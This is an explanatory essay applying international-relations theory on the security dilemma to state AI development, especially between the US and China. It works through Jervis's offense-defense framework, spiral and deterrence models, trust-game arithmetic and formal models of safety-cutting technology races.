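# The Security Dilemma in State AI Development

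## What a security dilemma is and why AI may create one

In a security dilemma, measures that make one state safer make others less safe, even if nobody wants conflict. International relations scholars coined the term in the first years of nuclear weapons. Since the late 2010s, scholars have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), above all to the competition between the United States and China.

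Suppose a government helps its companies build a very large AI data center because it wants economic growth and software that can protect its banks and power grid from hackers. Officials in a rival country study satellite pictures of the building. They know the computers inside could also train a system that breaks into military networks or helps design weapons, and they can't tell from the pictures how the computers will be used. So they fund a data center of their own, and perhaps a way to disable the first one. The first government now has a new worry, although neither side set out to threaten anyone.

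### Fear without malice

The American political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz observed that groups have nearly always lived next to one another with no authority above them. Scholars call this condition "anarchy", meaning only that there is no government above governments. Such a group cannot count on anyone else for protection, so it gathers power. Its neighbors then feel less secure and gather power too, which makes the first group afraid again.

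The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea by studying past wars. In a 1950 lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he remarked that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he said, historians often find that each side was half right and that both were caught in a "terrible predicament" that set them at cross-purposes, so the conflict could arise without a villain. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Herz and Butterfield identified different root causes. Herz thought fear built conflict into relations between groups, while Butterfield thought that people who know their own motives are peaceful cannot imagine how those motives look to the other side. Better mutual understanding would therefore help more if Butterfield is right than if Herz is.

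Booth and Wheeler trace the security dilemma to an uncertainty that no government can remove. Weapons can serve defense or attack, foreign leaders are hard to read, and even a friendly leader may be gone in a few years. A government therefore has to judge whether a rival's preparations are defensive or aggressive, then choose between a show of strength and reassurance. If it judges wrongly, it either makes an enemy of a state that wasn't one or leaves itself open to coercion.

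Good intentions do not solve the problem. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Ramsay MacDonald explained British policy on naval disarmament to the Japanese between the world wars, he said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. But Japan had to consider what the ships could do, regardless of British intentions.

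### Arms races, open hostility and the prisoner's dilemma

An arms race is a narrower concept than a security dilemma and one possible result of it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) used political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which comparable rivals raise their military spending at abnormal rates under pressure from each other. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. Scharre cited an estimate that American military AI research received $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget, and concluded that the AI competition was a security dilemma, not an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) restates the argument and adds that arms races do not reliably lead to war.

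The $5 billion figure is out of date, but the conclusion depends less on it than on which spending is counted. Wallace's test excludes most AI spending because it is private and buys no weapons. A worried defense ministry in a rival state might well count it.

Once a government has concluded that another state is a definite threat, it faces what Booth and Wheeler call a strategic challenge, rather than a security dilemma. The government may be wrong. Two states that want only safety can each become convinced that the other is a threat, so confident speeches about a rival's ambitions are poor evidence of what the rival wants.

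Writers often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player most wants to arm while the other holds back, and each does better by arming whatever the other does, so both will arm if they play only once. Jervis contrasted this with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a poorer meal and leaves the others with nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter deserts only from fear that someone else is about to. Two states that want only safety resemble the hunters, and they could hold back if they trusted each other enough. Trust alone would not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player would exploit it. Jervis added that world politics is harder than the hunt, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors and partly because a state's means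 of protection endanger others.

### Two diagnoses with opposite cures

The *spiral model* is the view that hostility grows because each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes the sequence. One state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behavior, but the other becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The first state then decides it was too mild and punishes harder, so a small quarrel can grow into a war. Under this model, the remedy is conciliation. The usual example is the First World War, although Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, doubted that misread intentions were decisive in July 1914.

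The *deterrence model* is based on the 1930s. In this model, the rival wants to expand, and only firmness holds it back. A concession convinces the rival that threats work, so it demands more. When the conceding government finally refuses, the rival does not believe the refusal and goes too far. According to this model, a government should therefore stand firm from the beginning. A government that accepts the deterrence model will respond to a foreign data center by building faster and showing resolve, which a believer in the spiral model would warn against.

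### What states buy when they invest in AI

The largest expense is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers that supply electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year.

Training turns compute and data into a model, a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes foreign states' growing interest in the weights of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Protecting the weights requires separate investment in guarded sites, vetted staff and hardened networks. Even these measures can look threatening to other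 states, because they also make it harder to observe what a laboratory is doing.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of how nations acquire AI capacity, treats the supply of skilled workers as a limit on growth. Governments also guard this supply. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States because of security concerns. The same work also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment, which shows that state money can reach the industry through banks as well as ministries.

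Military applications are the part of state AI development that most resembles traditional armament. They include drones that find their own targets and software for command centers and supply lines. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame reports that in January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make American forces "AI-first".

Companies do most AI development. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The Chinese total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* consists of chips sold to companies based in China, which does not imply that the government owns them.

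AI is an awkward case for the security dilemma, which is a theory about states. One objection, which appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, is that the real race is between mostly American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. If so, much of the American buildup would go ahead even if the United States did not fear China. The objection weakens the claim that fear drives the buildup more than the claim that the buildup causes fear, because a foreign government has to plan for what the technology could do, whoever paid for it. Data centers, models and engineers are civilian assets that a state could turn to military use, which makes them a latent military capability.

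Unlike missiles, which have few uses, AI is a general-purpose technology that can spread through a whole economy, and Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. A state that held back from AI to ease tensions would give up economic growth and better health care as well as weapons. Even if a state used AI only for civilian purposes, its rival would have reason to worry, because greater wealth brings greater power. Scharre notes that Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

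Railways once raised the same difficulty. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about lines near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that a line built by Britain alone would give Britain a "defensive advantage", while one built by Russia alone would give Russia an "offensive" one. If both built, the lines would cancel out at some expense. The author therefore recommended building. He never considered that neither side might build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

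### The idea applied to AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) was an early attempt to apply the concept to AI. Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, argued that any new military technology sharpens the dilemma by adding uncertainty, and that AI adds uncertainty about both how armies will use it and how powerful it will become. The first kind has a precedent in the 1930s, when every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do but not how Germany would combine them in the *blitzkrieg*. Meserole also saw that commercial development can ease the dilemma, since open markets give each country information about what the other can do. A country that cut this trade to depend less on its rival would also know less about it.

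In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University finds Herz's conditions for a security dilemma between the United States and China: no binding treaty on AI, mutual suspicion, competitive measures, and less security for both. According to Xiao, measures that Washington justifies by national security, such as export controls, look like containment to Beijing. The paper is useful evidence of a Chinese scholar's view, but it does not show that AI in particular creates a security dilemma, because anarchy and suspicion exist between almost any two rivals, with or without AI.

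The newest version of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the mere possibility that the first state to reach it could dominate the world may set off an intense security dilemma. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence.

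### Four questions

How far AI development fits the description depends on four things about which evidence can be gathered.

Scholars use the term "distinguishability" for whether outsiders can tell attack from defense. Booth and Wheeler report that strategists doubt this distinction even for simple arms, since a shield helps the man with the sword. Russian and Chinese planners have viewed American missile defenses as a similar aid to attack. The offense-defense balance is a related concept that describes whether a given effort achieves more when put into attack or defense. Jervis expected cooperation to be easier where defending is easier than attacking. Whether AI favors attack or defense is unsettled. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points to Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have arguably favored the defender by making massed armored assaults ruinous.

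A security-seeking state wants only to be safe and would accept mutual restraint if it trusted the other side, while an expansionist state wants gains at others' expense even when it is safe. Jervis argued in 1988 that the dispute between the spiral and deterrence models is really about which kind of state one faces, and that rising hostility does not settle it. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, for example, but it mostly revealed aims that had been incompatible from the start. A state's intentions may remain unclear even to historians with access to all the records.

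Opacity is the difficulty of observing how far a rival's AI has advanced and what it can do. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles," as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same facts and each believe itself ahead. Chips can be counted, but in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI had to estimate who uses compute separately from who owns it, and it thinks most compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

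**How much do governments think coming first matters?** A first-mover advantage is the gain from reaching an advanced capability before a rival, and it is decisive if the rival can never recover. Experts disagree about its size. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. But governments act on what they believe. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the feared capabilities speculative, but says foreign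 governments might still be extremely concerned and even fear for their countries' survival.

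## Theory: when seeking safety produces rivalry

No state has a government above it, yet some neighbors arm against each other for decades while others barely guard the border. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the difference depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether offensive weapons and policies can be distinguished from defensive ones.

### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis separated two aspects of the offense-defense balance, cost and timing. Cost, which mainly affects arms races, is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. Timing, which mainly affects crises, is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to attack first or wait to be attacked.

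The cost of offsetting a rival's new arms can determine whether an arms race dies out. Suppose each state can cancel a dollar of its rival's new arms with fifty cents of defense. If one state adds $1 billion, the other answers with $500 million, the first replies with $250 million, and the additions soon become trivial. In total, the first state adds about $1.33 billion and the second about $0.67 billion. If canceling a dollar instead takes $1.20, each reply is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. Jervis noted in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that the idea of a spiral grew partly out of similar mathematics by Lewis Fry Richardson.

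When war seems possible and whoever strikes first can cripple the other side, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack before it loses the chance. When leaders expect wars to be short and decisive, they keep large forces ready, recruit allies in peacetime and react to ambiguous signs, because waiting for clear ones would be too dangerous.

To tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, Jervis proposed asking whether a weapon can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns pass this test. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns do poorly because they are especially useful for breaking through fortifications. Many other weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they must wait for planes to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield. The Spanish statesman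 Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction was hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis largely agreed with Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, who replied that practical people could still see that some things lay well to one side of the line, even if it could not be drawn finely.

The test relies on mobility, so it is not much help with a trained AI model, whose weights can run wherever there are suitable chips.

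Together the two variables give four possible worlds, which Jervis described roughly as follows.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell attack from defense** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, arms races are likely, and crises tend to become wars. | A milder security dilemma. Rivals of similar size can both be fairly safe and can react slowly. |
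| **Outsiders can tell attack from defense** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can buy different arms from aggressors, whose purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have little reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking. He argued that they would have been in the doubly stable world if they had understood the technology they already had. The same weapons can therefore lead to either world, depending on what governments believe about them.

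In his judgment, defense had the advantage for most of history, but states had no clear way to tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Fortifications make an attack harder, but the armies that support them can also be used to attack. Under these conditions, how much a state spends on arms is better evidence of its aims than the kind of arms it buys. Even so, a state that spends heavily may be frightened rather than ambitious, and a rival that takes the spending as proof of aggression will make it more frightened.

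Being able to tell offensive arms from defensive ones does not remove every problem. If defending is too expensive, a peaceful state will buy offensive arms anyway. It may also want them to recapture lost ground or to help an ally. Aggressors also build forts to protect one border while they attack across another.

In Jervis's nuclear examples, whether a missile threatens the other side's forces depends largely on where it is based. Land-based missiles can hit the other side's missiles as well as its cities, so every new one is a possible threat. Submarine missiles can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use against other submarines. Each side can therefore build as many as it likes without endangering the other's, and a state can show that it has no plans for a first strike by staying out of antisubmarine research. Jervis conceded that governments would still compete if they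 believed that the number of missiles itself impressed other countries. If AI resembles nuclear forces in this respect, different AI systems may belong in different worlds in Jervis's scheme, and it would be a mistake to classify AI as a whole.

### How much trust restraint requires

A government facing a particular rival also has to consider what it could lose and how much it trusts that rival. These considerations can be formalized as a simple game in which two security-seeking states each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers are the values one state places on each outcome.

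| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. So even though both states like mutual restraint best, a government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to restrain should race.

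An expansionist state that rated racing alone at 5 would instead face a prisoner's dilemma, and would race no matter how much it trusted its rival.

Jervis believed that fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. In the game, raising the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1 lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. His example was Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait for a troublemaker to show its intentions before responding. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by the time those intentions were clear. Inspections help by giving each side reason to expect restraint from the other. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because a cheat gains little and the victim finds out early. A larger prize for racing alone raises the required trust.

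A rival is less likely to hold back than to be peaceful, because peaceful states can be afraid too. Suppose that nine rivals in ten are peaceful, but three in ten of those are too frightened to hold back. The chance of restraint is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. That is just under the threshold, so the remaining peaceful states race as well, even though only one state in ten wanted to race. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, discusses a similar result by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in which the fear of being left behind leads peaceful states to race.

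### The mistake at the center of the spiral model

Governments decide how far to trust a rival largely by watching what it does. According to the psychological version of the spiral model, a government that arms for defense wrongly assumes its rival knows this, so it mistakes the rival's defensive response for aggression.

At US Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally suggested that a nation had no cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning an attack. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and quoted a Biblical line about the guilty who flee "when no man pursueth." Jervis saw two linked failures of empathy in this exchange. A government that knows it is peaceful assumes that its rival knows this too. If the rival then objects or arms itself, the government rules out fear as the reason and concludes that the rival is planning aggression. As American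 troops neared the Chinese border during the Korean War, Acheson again saw no danger, because he believed China understood that the United States was not a threat. When China intervened, Jervis recounts, American leaders could explain it only by China's unremitting hostility.

The effect of the mistake can be calculated. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.6 that its rival is security-seeking and 0.4 that it is expansionist. A security-seeking rival would build a large new AI data center with probability 0.8, because it is afraid, and an expansionist one would do so with probability 0.9. The observer sees the rival build. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rival is security-seeking becomes

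(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.84 ≈ 0.57.

It has barely moved, because either kind of state would probably have built. Now suppose the observer forgets that the rival fears it. A peaceful state with nothing to fear would rarely need the data center, so the observer replaces the 0.8 with 0.2:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

The observer, who first thought the rival was probably peaceful, now thinks it is probably expansionist. If the rival builds again, and the observer counts this as separate evidence, the estimated probability that it is peaceful drops to 0.07. An observer who remembered that the rival might be building out of fear would have to see it build four times before thinking it more likely to be expansionist than not.

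If the rival does not build, the careful observer's estimate that it is security-seeking rises from 0.6 to 0.75. This is enough to pass the trust game's threshold of 2/3, assuming that security-seeking states answer restraint with restraint. If many rivals were in fact security-seeking and built 80 percent of the time, careful observers' estimates would average about 0.61 after one decision, slightly nearer the truth than before, while forgetful observers' estimates would average about 0.38.

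A government that makes this mistake will also underestimate the risks of arming. In 1974 Richard Perle, then a Senate aide and later an assistant secretary of defense, described the case for building up American forces when Soviet intentions were in doubt. The United States would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive, and would only have wasted some money if it was not. Jervis noted that this argument assumes a peaceful rival will not see the buildup as a threat.

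Other mistakes can start a spiral. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout mentions schoolbooks that leave out a nation's past aggression, which leads its citizens to see its former victims' complaints as malice. It also mentions the false belief that states usually give in to threats. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes these blunders from a spiral in which nobody misunderstands anything. A state may know that its defenses endanger a neighbor and expect a hostile response, yet see no other way to be safe. More honest history and closer study of the other side can correct a blunder, but they will not help if the neighbor's fear is accurate.

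### Suspicion without bias

Suspicion can grow without psychological bias. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) analyzed an arms race between states that reason correctly from incomplete information. Each state is either security-seeking or expansionist. It has private intelligence about its rival that is right more often than not, but it does not know what the rival has concluded about it. Each then decides whether to build arms, observes the other's decision and may attack.

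A security-seeking state that trusts its rival can refrain from building arms, but a frightened one may build them and so look like an expansionist state. The rival cannot tell whether fear or ambition is behind the buildup, so it reasonably becomes more suspicious. The spiral depends on each side's doubts about both what the other wants and what it believes. The model also needs an advantage in striking first, because without one there would be no danger of war between two security-seeking states. Kydd found that weak states, and those that would suffer most from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to refrain from building as a sign of peaceful intentions.

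This result makes it harder to dismiss the security dilemma as a failure of imagination. It is also reassuring in one respect, because states that learn rationally should be right about each other more often than wrong, as the careful observers in the numerical example were. Kydd later concluded that peaceful states can spiral into conflict, but that most spirals are probably not between peaceful states.

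Rivals' ability to recover from their errors may depend on whether the errors are public. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) find that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, private ones lead to conflict traps, and limited memory leads to cycles of conflict. A secret, mistaken intelligence estimate of a rival's AI program would be a private misperception, and the rival could hardly correct an error it did not know about.

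### When firmness works better

The spiral model requires a misjudgment only by the government that punishes, whereas the deterrence model involves misjudgments by both the government that makes the concession and the rival that later ignores its warnings.

MIT OpenCourseWare's handout lists conditions under which each model is likely to apply. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is testing whether others have noticed. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely thinks it is a victim. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong or its claim has no merit. They are also riskier when they add to the rival's power, because a state that can take more may start to want more. A concession on advanced chips would carry this last risk, because the chips would help the rival build what the first state fears.

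The political scientist Charles Glaser, who refined both models in 1992, treated greed and insecurity as separate qualities that a state can have at the same time. A hard line might restrain such a state's ambitions but give it new reasons to be afraid, while a soft line might ease its fears but encourage its ambitions. Glaser's argument gives distinguishability a second use. A government that can protect itself with plainly defensive measures need not decide in advance which kind of rival it has, because such measures frustrate an expansionist state without frightening a peaceful one. Jervis likewise recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if a government misjudged its rival's intentions, but he admitted that neither officials nor scholars had fully worked out how to design them.

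### Do security-seeking states have anything to fight about?

In a 1996 article, Randall Schweller objected to theories in which states want only safety. If every state were content with what it had, he argued, none would threaten another and none would have reason to be afraid. In his view, states that really do want to expand start most of the trouble, and theorists who overlook them mistake their victims' sensible precautions for part of a tragedy that no one intended.

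The trust game partly answers Schweller. Its calm states raced because one rival in ten was expansionist and some of the others were frightened, so two peaceful states could race each other with no expansionist state involved. But Schweller is right that states need some reason to suspect each other. If expansionist states had never existed, it would be hard to explain why anyone put the chance of facing one at 10 percent. Kydd's conclusion that most spirals are not tragic also fits Schweller's view better than it fits the classic spiral model.

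John Mearsheimer's objection is nearly the opposite of Schweller's. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, especially their future intentions. He concluded that great powers should gain as much power as they can, and that a security-seeking state will therefore act much like an expansionist one.

Uncertainty alone does not lead to this conclusion, since restraint in the trust game required only a 2/3 probability that the rival would also hold back. The threshold depends heavily on what the state would lose by holding back alone. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is at least 12/13, or about 92 percent. Mearsheimer's argument is therefore strongest when misplaced trust would be ruinous. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence could end its independence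 would need to be nearly certain of the rival's restraint before it held back. A government that expected to catch up within a year or two could hold back with much less certainty.

Evan Montgomery argued in 2006 that peaceful states can sometimes show that they are peaceful, but that opportunities to do so are rare. A concession large enough to convince a suspicious rival will usually leave the state exposed if that rival turns out to be expansionist. A smaller, safer concession won't convince the rival, because an expansionist state could easily make it too. If Montgomery is right, two security-seeking states are less likely to recognize each other's motives in time, though they still could.

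*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) complicates the division into two kinds of state by pointing out that some states expand because they believe nothing else will make them safe. Conciliating such a state may be as futile as appeasing a conqueror, even though its motives are defensive. The paper also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, changes in relative power or their own standards of safety prevent such a bargain. If each side feels safe only with the larger army, perfect knowledge of the other's motives will not make both feel safe. The same would be true of two governments that each felt safe only with a lead in frontier AI.

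### What theory leaves to observation

Deduction can show that rivalry requires neither malice nor irrationality, and it can identify the conditions that make rivalry more likely. But it cannot determine whether trust between two particular governments is 0.6 or 0.9, how either would rank the outcomes of a race, or how likely a frightened state is to build.

A state's behavior is limited evidence of its motives, as the data center example showed. Jervis made this point about the Cold War. Hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. If behavior alone revealed which motive was at work, governments would presumably recognize a security dilemma when they were in one. He therefore looked to the archives. If fear had driven both sides, their private records should show leaders who regretted the hostility, were open to ways of reducing it and did not seize chances to expand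 unless they thought their security required it.

Even good records can leave a state's motives open to argument. Jervis read recent scholarship as suggesting that Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to increase the pressure on West Berlin, which makes the motive look offensive. But Khrushchev probably wanted that pressure to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and prop up the East German government, which makes it look defensive. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin remembers reading Jervis's article three or four times before realizing that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. When they met, Gavin asked him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

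Outsiders have no comparable archives for the American and Chinese AI programs, but they can still look for acts that one kind of state would be much more likely to take than the other. Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, as quoted in a set of study notes called the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, advises people who disagree about a rival to ask themselves what the rival could do that would test their view. Someone who thinks China is arming out of fear, for example, might predict how China would respond if the United States offered a limit on AI development that left both countries safe.

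## Formal models: what changes if the first to advanced AI is expected to win

Under a limit on AI development, each government would have to give up its chance of being first and trust the other to do the same. This is hardest for a government that expects the first state with advanced AI to win permanently. In the trust game, restraint was the better choice if the rival was at least 2/3 likely to hold back. If the government comes to expect a longer-lasting lead, it might value racing alone at 3.5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, and the trust needed rises to 0.8. At a value of 4, the government would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. Above 4, winning alone is better than mutual restraint, so no amount of trust is enough and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

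Fear of losing has a milder effect. If racing alone is again worth 3 and the value of being left behind falls from 0 to −4, restraint is worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and the threshold is 6/7, or about 86 percent. However bad coming second is, some level of trust short of certainty is still enough to justify restraint. Good inspections could therefore persuade a government that fears losing, but not one that prefers winning to mutual restraint, which would need some penalty for racing or reward for holding back.

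These payoffs reflect a government's beliefs about the technology, which affect its choice whether or not they are true. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Cutting corners to come first

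Believing that the first to build advanced AI will gain a decisive lead can also make racers take fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that each choose a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

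How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know about capability. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds a percentage point of risk. This loss cancels the gain, so neither team cuts. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak. If both capabilities are common knowledge, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader whose capability is 0.5 higher sets *s* at 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

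For *μ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race much safer. Extra teams make it more dangerous in this model, because a team that expects to win only one time in five has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals also increases the danger. Taken at face value, this result would be an argument against letting rivals inspect each other's laboratories.

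### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

The case against openness rests partly on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed it, on the grounds that research involves luck. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* measures how reliably the better effort comes first. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

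They call *m* "decisiveness", which is easily confused with a decisive first-mover advantage. *m* measures how likely a small lead is to win the race, while a first-mover advantage concerns what the winner gets. Their model, like the earlier one, represents belief in such an advantage as enmity, meaning how bad it is to lose. Higher enmity leads states to spend less on safety, and a higher *m* usually does too.

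Openness then has two opposite effects. States may discover that they are far apart, so the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard has little reason to gamble. Or they may discover that they are nearly level and cut safety to get ahead. When small leads are reliable, the second effect is stronger and openness is dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. When luck matters more, level rivals gain little by cutting safety. Secrecy is then worse, because a state that knows it is weak keeps taking risks when it cannot see its rival's capability. In one worked example with high enmity, openness is safer below *m* = 6 and secrecy is safer above it.

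Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb. They kept their results secret, and in 1945 they ran the first test even though some physicists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits, but it is weak evidence for *m* in particular, because the United States had also entered the war in the meantime.

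In both models, the states choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they either wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least. Each state always knows the other's progress, so the model compares different gaps between rivals instead of openness and secrecy. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and narrowing the gap increases the danger. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, narrowing the gap reduces the danger.

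This last result seems to contradict the finding that close races are the worst. The models differ in what a state can do once it has drawn level. In the one-shot models, it can only give up more safety. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it can deploy a less powerful version that it now understands better and still have a fair chance of winning, while a state that is behind has to deploy its most powerful version.

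They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above 20 percent, both wait. Reducing the chance from 21 percent to 16 would therefore lead both to deploy versions they had held back, and the total risk would rise.

For AI, the effect of openness depends on what governments believe about the race. Sharing information about progress should calm two governments that expect a long contest with many setbacks, but it could alarm them if they believed a lead of a few months would be decisive and then learned that they were level. *The IAEA Solution* presents a related model of a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of pre-eminence are high,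 such a pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of gap between the rivals.

All these models assume that a race is already under way and that the level of enmity is fixed. They are good for explaining how a race might erode safety, but much less useful for explaining how two peaceful states come to race. They also leave out the possibility that one state attacks the other.

### Why racing may defeat itself

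In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the danger of attack. They argue that the premises of those who want the United States to race also make racing extremely dangerous. Those premises, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

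A rival that thinks its survival is at stake has good reason to stop the racing state's project before it is finished, by force if necessary. The rival might not act if it failed to understand the stakes, but the argument assumes that it does understand them. Secrecy could also prevent an attack, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race is close and the racing state may well lose.

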